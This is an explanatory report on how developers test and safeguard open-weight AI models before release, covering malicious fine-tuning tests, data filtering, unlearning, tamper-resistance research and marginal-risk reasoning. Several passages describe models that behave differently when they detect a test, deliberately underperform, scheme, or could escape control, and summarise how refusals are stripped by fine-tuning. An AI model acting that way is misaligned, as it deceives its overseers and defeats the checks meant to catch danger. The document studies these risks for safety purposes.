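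The change in cybersecurity has been even greater. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers and struggled to carry out complex attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos is a closed model, but open-weight models are only months behind in cyber capabilities, so some could reach a similar level by late 2026.

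The newer models make gpt-oss less of a concern, because attackers now have better options. They also mean that a developer publishing a model today cannot cite OpenAI's 0% scores on the simulated networks as evidence that open-weight models are bad at hacking.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and can process images and audio as well as text. The company mainly asked whether publishing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether dangerous abilities would be easier to use because the models can process images and audio, or because they are easy to obtain and customise.

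Thinking Machines ran its own tests in three areas. It tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It tested how they responded to a broad range of other harmful requests, including ones that involved using tools. It also tested them on harmful requests paired with harmless lookalikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results in all three areas were similar to those of other open-weight models.

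Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage its users' work or recognise when it was being tested. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covered far fewer kinds of harm.

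The company also suppressed refusals in versions of the model to estimate what an attacker could get from it. It concluded from all this work that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what was already available.

Outsiders have much less information about Inkling than about gpt-oss. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model resists harmful requests, according to its model card. The card gives no scores for weapons or hacking, and none for the versions without refusals. It also doesn't specify the imagined attacker's resources. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. The company published a fuller account on July 31, sixteen days after the weights, too late for any objection to affect the release.

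On most of the general tests in the model card, at least one other open-weight model did better than Inkling, which makes the verdict plausible. But general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, and a model that is no worse than the others may still be unsafe if the others are becoming more dangerous.

In November, the company changed the order for Inkling 2 Small. It first offered the model only on its own service and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished.

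### Why passing a test proves little

A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester may have prompted it badly, used poor tools or stopped too early. For this reason, David Krueger warned Canadian legislators about the limits of tests, adding that no amount of investment was likely to solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

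Zhang reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but could not confidently rule out that it would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clear answers might soon become difficult or impossible to get. As models approach a dangerous level of capability, testers have to make finer distinctions, and a small error can change their conclusion.

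A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish the two more often. Such a model could refuse harmful requests in tests and comply elsewhere, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning offers some protection, because training that rewards success tends to bring out abilities a model would otherwise not show. It protects less against a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because the developer may never see the behaviour that needs correcting.

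Even an accurate result describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. People can later combine the same weights with better tools and training methods. The search company Perplexity, for example, appears to have built its Deep Research product by adding web browsing to DeepSeek's R1. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the cybersecurity tests came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Developers across the AI industry are trying to fix these problems, and someone could apply their solutions to gpt-oss years after its release.

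### Whom the test is meant to represent

A test result also depends on what kind of attacker the test assumes. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many describe attackers vaguely or not at all. Magic, which makes coding models, was unusually specific and described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe attackers. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions, even though they have the least control after release.

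Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before testing. OpenAI specified most of them for gpt-oss, as the table shows.

| Attribute | The attacker in OpenAI's study |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong machine-learning skills, but unable to build such a model from scratch |
| Prior domain knowledge | Enough to collect specialised data |
| Organisational capacity | Not stated |
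| Operational infrastructure | Good systems for training models |
| Financial capacity | A large computing budget, such as a seven-figure sum in dollars |
| Time horizon | Not stated |

The missing details can change the result. A group with a year can make many more attempts than one with a week, and Zhang asks whether a tester should allow a model 5 tries or 100. On OpenAI's estimate of 367 tries, an attacker who has time and can work unobserved might succeed where a hurried one would not.

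Attackers can also start from models that others have already modified. OpenAI notes that assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, but a novice could download the finished model from someone else. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own work and then releases the weights for others to develop further. OpenAI put that case outside the scope of its study, although an open licence makes it quite likely.

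### Making the tests stronger

A malicious fine-tuning test should still catch more dangerous models than an ordinary test, because it covers whatever the ordinary test would have found as well as the effects of modifications that people are likely to make. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a tenth of models are dangerous and that no test rejects a safe one. If an ordinary test catches 30% of the dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 7%. If a fine-tuning test catches 80%, a pass reduces it to about 2%. Nobody knows the true figures for either kind of test.

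Despite its name, a "worst case" test shows only that the model can become at least as dangerous as the version the developer made. That version approximates the most dangerous one possible only if the developer is at least as good at modifying models as any attacker. This was a reasonable assumption for OpenAI in August 2025, because few others had comparable training methods. It is less reasonable for a small company that tests its own model in a hurry, and it becomes less reasonable for every developer as good methods spread.

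Developers could make the results more convincing by publishing in advance the score that would stop a release, so that nobody can change it after the tests. METR recommends fixed public thresholds, or at least sharing any changes with the public or outside reviewers before testing starts. Zhang also wants developers to describe the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial.

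They could also give the strongest competing model the same training. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model in its comparison, but doing it for one would have shown how much the difference in training affected the results. For biology, an uplift trial with the fine-tuned version would show whether higher scores mean real help for novices. The trial would need tight security because participants would be using a model that its developer had deliberately made dangerous.

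Outside testers need more time and freedom. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR did not change its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. Independent researchers can also study weights after release, and in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines offers them up to $50,000 in computing credits for work that includes measuring and forecasting risk. Their findings come too late to stop that release, but they can improve the tests for the next one.

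Developers should leave a margin between the worst result they find and the level they consider unacceptable. The margin should be wider if the tools were basic, the testing was short or the model is likely to improve much with better software. Wallace and colleagues recommend assessing a model's absolute level of danger as well as comparing it with other models. Otherwise a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them failing its test.

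## Filtering training data and building safeguards that survive modification

A release test can show whether a finished model is too dangerous to publish, but it doesn't make the model safer. If the model fails, the developer must withhold it or train it differently, which may mean repeating months of work. A company that runs the model on its own servers could instead leave a dangerous ability in the weights and rely on filters and monitoring, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that safety work on open-weight models has to start earlier, with what the model learns.

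Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for this work in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They start from the premise that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make undoing it laborious. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how much further training is needed to undo the safeguard.

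### Why refusals give way

Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and this leaves the knowledge in place. Someone who wants to use that knowledge only has to change the model's behaviour, which takes far less work than teaching the model biology or chemistry.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full and convincing answer, and counted only modified versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable.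 Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so users can weaken refusals by accident.

### Removing material before training

A developer can filter its training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether, removing the text that would teach it and training on the rest.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using filtered data for some models and unfiltered data for others. The filter first searched for terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology. Any document with at least two of those terms went to a small language model, which classified the content as concerning or not. In the strictest version, the team skipped the language model and removed every flagged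 document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The team then asked the models about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The team saw no drop in their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

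Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened those other protections but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

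O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

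Filtering is much weaker when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models with up to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting virus proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing families, using sequences from a public database, restored nearly all of the lost performance at a computing cost of at most about $80.

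Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise filter that removes individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A document about something else may contain a few sentences of medicine, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Their largest token-filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

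Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging. But Inkling is more than 500 times the size of the largest model in that study, so the trend would have to hold far beyond the sizes tested to apply to it.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's results were much less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without those cuts. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

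OpenAI's results most likely differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because OpenAI removed much less. A model trained on half of a large biology collection still sees a great deal of biology. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every relevant document and accepted losing many harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, using models that had the same design and differed mainly in the filtering. OpenAI compared two separate products, so other differences in training could have hidden an effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested factual knowledge, while OpenAI's tests included questions about troubleshooting experiments, where good reasoning may make up for missing facts.

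Model size could also affect how well filtering works, but it isn't clear whether larger models make it easier or harder. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better in larger models. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each example that slips through, and so need more thorough filtering. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes the question hard to settle.

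The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence that light filtering achieves little, but weak evidence that thorough filtering would also achieve little. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that if the missing data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding it back.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it takes much less computation than training a new one. The developer collects text on the subject the model should forget and text on what it should keep. Further training then scrambles the model's internal processing of the first subject while holding the rest steady. Afterwards, the model does badly on questions about that subject.

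However, Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that a little further training, even on unrelated text, can bring it back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier tests in which leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88%.

Rathi and Radford compared unlearning with filtering. The unlearned model was initially worse at medicine than the filtered models. But at 1.8 billion parameters, it caught up with an ordinary model after training on one-thirteenth as much medical text as was needed by the model whose training data had individual tokens removed. A model's apparent ignorance at release is therefore a poor guide to how long that ignorance will last.

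Teaching a model false information has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers they had rewritten to contain errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biology questions after this training. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Researchers are now trying to block relearning itself. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes that developers simulate the training an attacker might attempt, find which parts of the network respond, and make those parts less sensitive to further training.

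### Rehearsing the attack

In tamper-resistant training, a developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm before release, and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attempts less effective. Ideally, a real attack would then take almost as much effort as training a new model.

Existing safeguards fall well short of reliably surviving modification. Casper and colleagues observe that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that developers train each defence against a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can try others.

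Hossain and colleagues show how a weak test can mislead even an honest designer. They tuned a defence called Booster against a mild attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. On one Qwen model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence they had tuned this way.

A defence can also look good because it has damaged the model. A method called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%. Similarly, an attack can look more dangerous than it is if it damages the model. When Hossain and colleagues pushed a Qwen model towards harmful answers without regard for its other abilities, its general score fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with requests, but its answers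 may not have been very useful.

The test questions themselves can give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues started from a public biology test on which always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that earlier tests of two leading defences had assumed too narrow a range of attacks.

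Hossain and colleagues tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, so their results don't count against filtering.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

Some of the newest work combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) removed the most medical 20% of their training text. Once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters and measured how much medical text each one needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest size.

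| Method | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But the barrier is still low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is roughly the length of twenty books and only 0.01% of the model's original training data.

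It is also far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, using the most efficient training settings for the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues measured how larger models answered specialised questions. A developer therefore can't compare safeguards using token counts from different papers.

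Glarou and Jaggi also tried a version that shared some training statistics between ordinary learning and suppression. It seemed to suppress medical knowledge far more strongly, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so a developer that tested only the finished model would have picked the wrong version.

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material but confine that knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) both explore this. The 2026 work uses models with many "experts", sections that switch on for different inputs. Hazardous text changes only certain experts, and the model learns to handle ordinary text without them. The developer could keep the full model for trusted users and publish a version without those experts.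 According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of separation only at small scale.

### What these methods leave open

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information that someone supplies later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models summaries of biology papers that contained the answers, the models used them well. Adding circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, largely prevented this, but none of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

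How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model. A model that understands the subject might still search better than one that doesn't, just as human experts search better than novices. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea in large models.

Filtering is hardest when the danger comes from a general skill. Specialised facts about pathogens appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of them and still have a useful model. Breaking into a computer depends largely on reading code, spotting mistakes and working through a long task, which people also want from a coding assistant. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as an unsolved case because the two are closely intertwined. They add that nobody can yet reliably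 predict which abilities a model will develop from harmless data. These methods therefore offer the least protection against cyberattacks, even though models' hacking skills have improved quickly since gpt-oss.

Filtering also does little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because those come from only a few documents.

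Filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents, and Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology. In the largest protein model, filtering reduced accuracy mainly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and had almost no effect on some other virus families. Researchers working on HIV drugs would lose a useful tool, while the safety benefit would depend on whether the filter had weakened the abilities that matter for weapons. A laboratory with its own data could restore the abilities it needs for less than $100 of computing, but an attacker could use the same method.

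*Position* (2026), a paper about how safety methods could serve censors, raises the broader objection that a developer or government can use the same filters to remove historical events or political views from a model. Publishing what a filter removes, at least by category, would make such censorship easier to detect.

### How much weight they can bear today

Thorough filtering is the most durable of the established methods, and it is worth doing for biology. It can stop people who simply ask a downloaded model for help, and it can slow down people who lack the right data or the skill to use it. It won't stop a group that has both from restoring the removed knowledge and sharing the retrained model. A developer should therefore run its malicious fine-tuning test on the filtered model, using the kind of data it removed as part of the test.

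In the worked example of the release decision, publishing at once was worth 3, and waiting to learn whether the model was dangerous was worth 7.2. A safeguard that cut the loss from a dangerous model by a quarter, from 60 to 45, would raise the value of publishing at once to only 4.5. It would have to cut the loss by 70% to make publishing at once as good as waiting. None of these experiments measures how far a safeguard reduces real harm, so a developer has no good basis for claiming a cut that large, least of all for cyberattacks.

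## Comparing the release with what is already available

A model that fails a malicious fine-tuning test may still add little danger if attackers can already download one that is just as capable. Many developers therefore look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not.

A developer can't do anything about models that are already public, so it makes sense to ask what difference its own release would make. Withholding a model prevents misuse only by people who lack a good substitute. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it published gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines relied mainly on it for Inkling.

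In the worked example of the release decision, publishing a dangerous model causes a loss of 60. If existing public models would already let the same attackers cause four fifths of that harm, the release adds a loss of only 12. Publishing at once is then worth 7.8 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12), more than the 7.2 from waiting to find out whether the model is dangerous.

But the developer also has to count only the benefits that existing models don't already provide. If existing models already give people four fifths of the benefit, publishing at once is worth only 0.6 and waiting is worth 1.44. Existing models strengthen the case for publishing at once only if they already account for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Developers can easily miss this, because a marginal-risk assessment covers only the harm.

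### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models and applied them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here they range from lone hackers to groups that work for states.
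2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already have an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them. They also have older tools, such as programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
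4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with an open model. They also doubted that hosts could reliably spot such misuse of closed models, since looking for flaws is a normal part of security work.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular testing tool, and Google used them to explain how malicious programs work.
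6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

A 2024 assessment concluded that the marginal risk was low. It stated its assumptions, so a reader in late 2026 can see why that conclusion needs another look. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview are far better at finding software flaws than the models available in 2024, and open-weight models are not far behind.

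Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed long before open models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open image models made it much easier for people without special skills to produce images of a particular person. Users could easily get around the guardrails, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. People had already been harmed. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but that platforms could still act against the images and models tailored to make them.

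They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Four contained no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study, for example, reported that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but did not establish how much of it people could already find online. Two other studies from early 2024 found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting such information. The results of the 2026 uplift trial by Scale AI and its partners are less reassuring.

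Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Missing evidence of marginal risk also doesn't show that the risk is small, which matters a lot when the developer cannot reverse its decision. They acknowledge that their method covers only known kinds of misuse, so a developer that follows all six steps could still miss a harm nobody has thought of.

### Choosing a baseline

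The result of a comparison depends on the baseline against which the developer measures the added risk. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which kind they used.

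The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a determined novice has a 13% chance of completing some harmful task with a new model, and that the developer will accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points over the baseline.

| Baseline | Novice's chance without the new model | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only internet search | 2% | 11 points | Fail |
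| The best AI of 2023 | 4% | 9 points | Fail |
| The developer's previous model | 8% | 5 points | Fail |
| The best existing open-weight model | 12% | 1 point | Pass |
| A competitor's hosted model, with its safeguards bypassed | 15% | None | Pass |

The comparison with internet search measures the total effect of AI on the novice's chances. The comparison with the developer's previous model is easy to run, but it is not very informative if that model was already dangerous or if others have overtaken it. The best existing open-weight model is usually the right baseline for a developer that wants to know what its own release would change, because attackers will have that model whatever the developer decides.

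A hosted model is a much weaker baseline than an open-weight one for a decision to publish weights. Suppose the best open-weight model in the table gave the novice only an 8% chance. The new model would then pass only when compared with the competitor's hosted model. If the competitor fixed its safeguards a month later, the published model would give the novice a chance 5 percentage points higher than anything else available, and nobody could withdraw it. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that hosted models are safe, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend examining how well a host's safeguards work in practice.

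Two models with equal test scores can also differ in risk. A new model that was as capable as Kimi K3 but ran on one processor instead of 64 would give many more people access to the same abilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows that practice varied among the industry body's members in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before adding safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools then available, including open-weight models. Meta looked for harmful outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models.

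A fixed baseline gives everyone a stable standard, but the Frontier Model Forum says a company that sticks to it may fall behind less careful competitors. The Forum also says the baseline can become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals can buy a new hacking tool in 2026, for example, a comparison with what was available in 2023 may exaggerate what a model adds.

### Small increases that add up

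A moving baseline has a more serious problem. Suppose each new release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After n releases, the risk is

starting risk × 1.05ⁿ.

Suppose a rule lets each release raise risk by up to 5% over what is already available. Ten releases at that limit raise the risk by 63%, and twenty raise it by 165%, although no single release breaks the rule. If a dozen developers each publish two models a year, the first ten releases take five months. The Frontier Model Forum calls this buildup "risk creep". Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look safe when judged this way while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

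Irreversibility makes the problem worse, because a published model stays in the baseline. If three of the ten models were hosted and their developers withdrew them after discovering problems, the increase would fall from 63% to 41%, assuming each withdrawal undid that model's 5% increase. If all ten were open-weight models, the increase would stay at 63%. A mistake also makes later releases look better, because once a developer has published a model that is more dangerous than it realised, the next developer can correctly conclude that its own model adds very little.

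The 63% figure assumes that every release adds the full 5%. Many add nothing, because a better open-weight model already exists, and some reduce risk by helping defenders. But developers may not be able to tell these cases apart. Current tests are so rough that a 5% increase could easily fall within the margin of error.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose to stop risk from accumulating by setting limits that do not move when other developers release new models. They accept comparisons with tools such as internet search, and they see some value in comparing models with one another. But they reject making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with earlier open-weight releases. Such a rule, they write, "would be a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy."

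For an open-weight model, a developer might leave a margin of safety by setting the limit halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer cannot rely on safeguards or withdraw the model. An increase too small to reach the limit would not block a release, but it should prompt more testing.

A limit like this could have changed the decision on gpt-oss. OpenAI's comparison with existing models supported publication, but the fine-tuned model beat the experts on one of OpenAI's biology tests, so it would have failed a limit set halfway to expert level on that test. The same model fell short of experts on another test, and Raman and colleagues do not say which tests should count, so someone would still have to choose.

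A limit measured from a fixed date can also become outdated. Now that several open-weight models are better than gpt-oss, blocking another model of the same ability would protect hardly anyone. A developer could address this by limiting both the increase in risk from each release and the total increase since a fixed date. For example, it could allow 5% per release and no more than 20% in total. Three releases, each 5% riskier than the last, would fit within that total, but a fourth would exceed it. At that point, the developer could still publish a model that added no risk, but not one that raised it by another 5%.

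### Company rules that refer to competitors

Some companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined these rules for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such a rule could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

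OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the same month. Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

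Meta's 2025 rule set a higher bar for calling a model too dangerous. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that model. Read literally, the rule could leave two equally dangerous models below that level, because each could substitute for the other.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such rules accurately. A company would have to know how capable its competitor's model is, but Anthropic could not even determine with certainty whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold. The company would also have to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, and competitors may keep those secret. Both are easier to assess when the competitor publishes its weights, because anyone can then download the model and test it.

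Even if a developer had perfect information about a competitor's dangerous model, weakening its own safeguards could raise the total risk. Misuse would stay at the same level only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely. An attacker may use the most famous model, or combine a model that is strong in chemistry with one that is better at planning.

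The reasoning is even less convincing for accidents. If two companies offer models that give bad health advice, the second company's users suffer harm they might otherwise have avoided. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model like it could double the overall chance of an escape.

Competitor clauses could also let the least careful company set the standard for everyone else, and if that company had released open weights, it could not undo the damage by withdrawing the model. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies consider existing open models when deciding how securely to protect their own weights. A careless open release could therefore also make it easier for companies that host their models to justify weaker protection against theft.

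Anthropic has broadened such a clause over time. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". In 2024, it extended the exception to cases in which a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that a revision in February 2026 went further and changed what Anthropic promises by default. The company had previously promised strong safeguards that it might lower if others did not match them, but it now promises less and will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

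Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, though, they prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. Relying on the old exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains some protection against that temptation. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. If it partly justifies going ahead by its low marginal risk while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish:

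- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. Anthropic hosts its models, so it can still change course after launch. A developer of open-weight models has more reason to take these steps and must finish them before publication.

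### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, the professor who warned Canadian legislators about the limits of testing, rejects marginal risk as a standard for developing dangerous AI. In a 2026 essay, he asks the reader to imagine a laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's behaviour acceptable. He adds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting lives at risk, and that developers should work together to avoid unacceptable dangers.

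The laboratory example is a good argument against careless uses of marginal risk, but a correct calculation also shows that the laboratory is unacceptable. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, the combined chance is about 2%, so each adds almost a full percentage point. By contrast, if an attacker needs only one of two equally capable public models, the second may add almost no risk. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide when models are substitutes for one another, as they often are in misuse, but it is a poor justification for release when each additional model can fail in its own way.

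Krueger's practical objections apply more directly to open weights. A developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps over the same period, for example by publishing five slightly better models instead of one much better one. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples within a year. Krueger suggested that a rule could limit the rate of increase, but had not seen anyone propose one.

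Krueger also calculated roughly that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, and argued that this is not enough to make a risk of human extinction acceptable. A critic answered that the marginal risk could be much smaller. Suppose there are three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. Krueger accepted that the original calculation was too simple and changed the essay.

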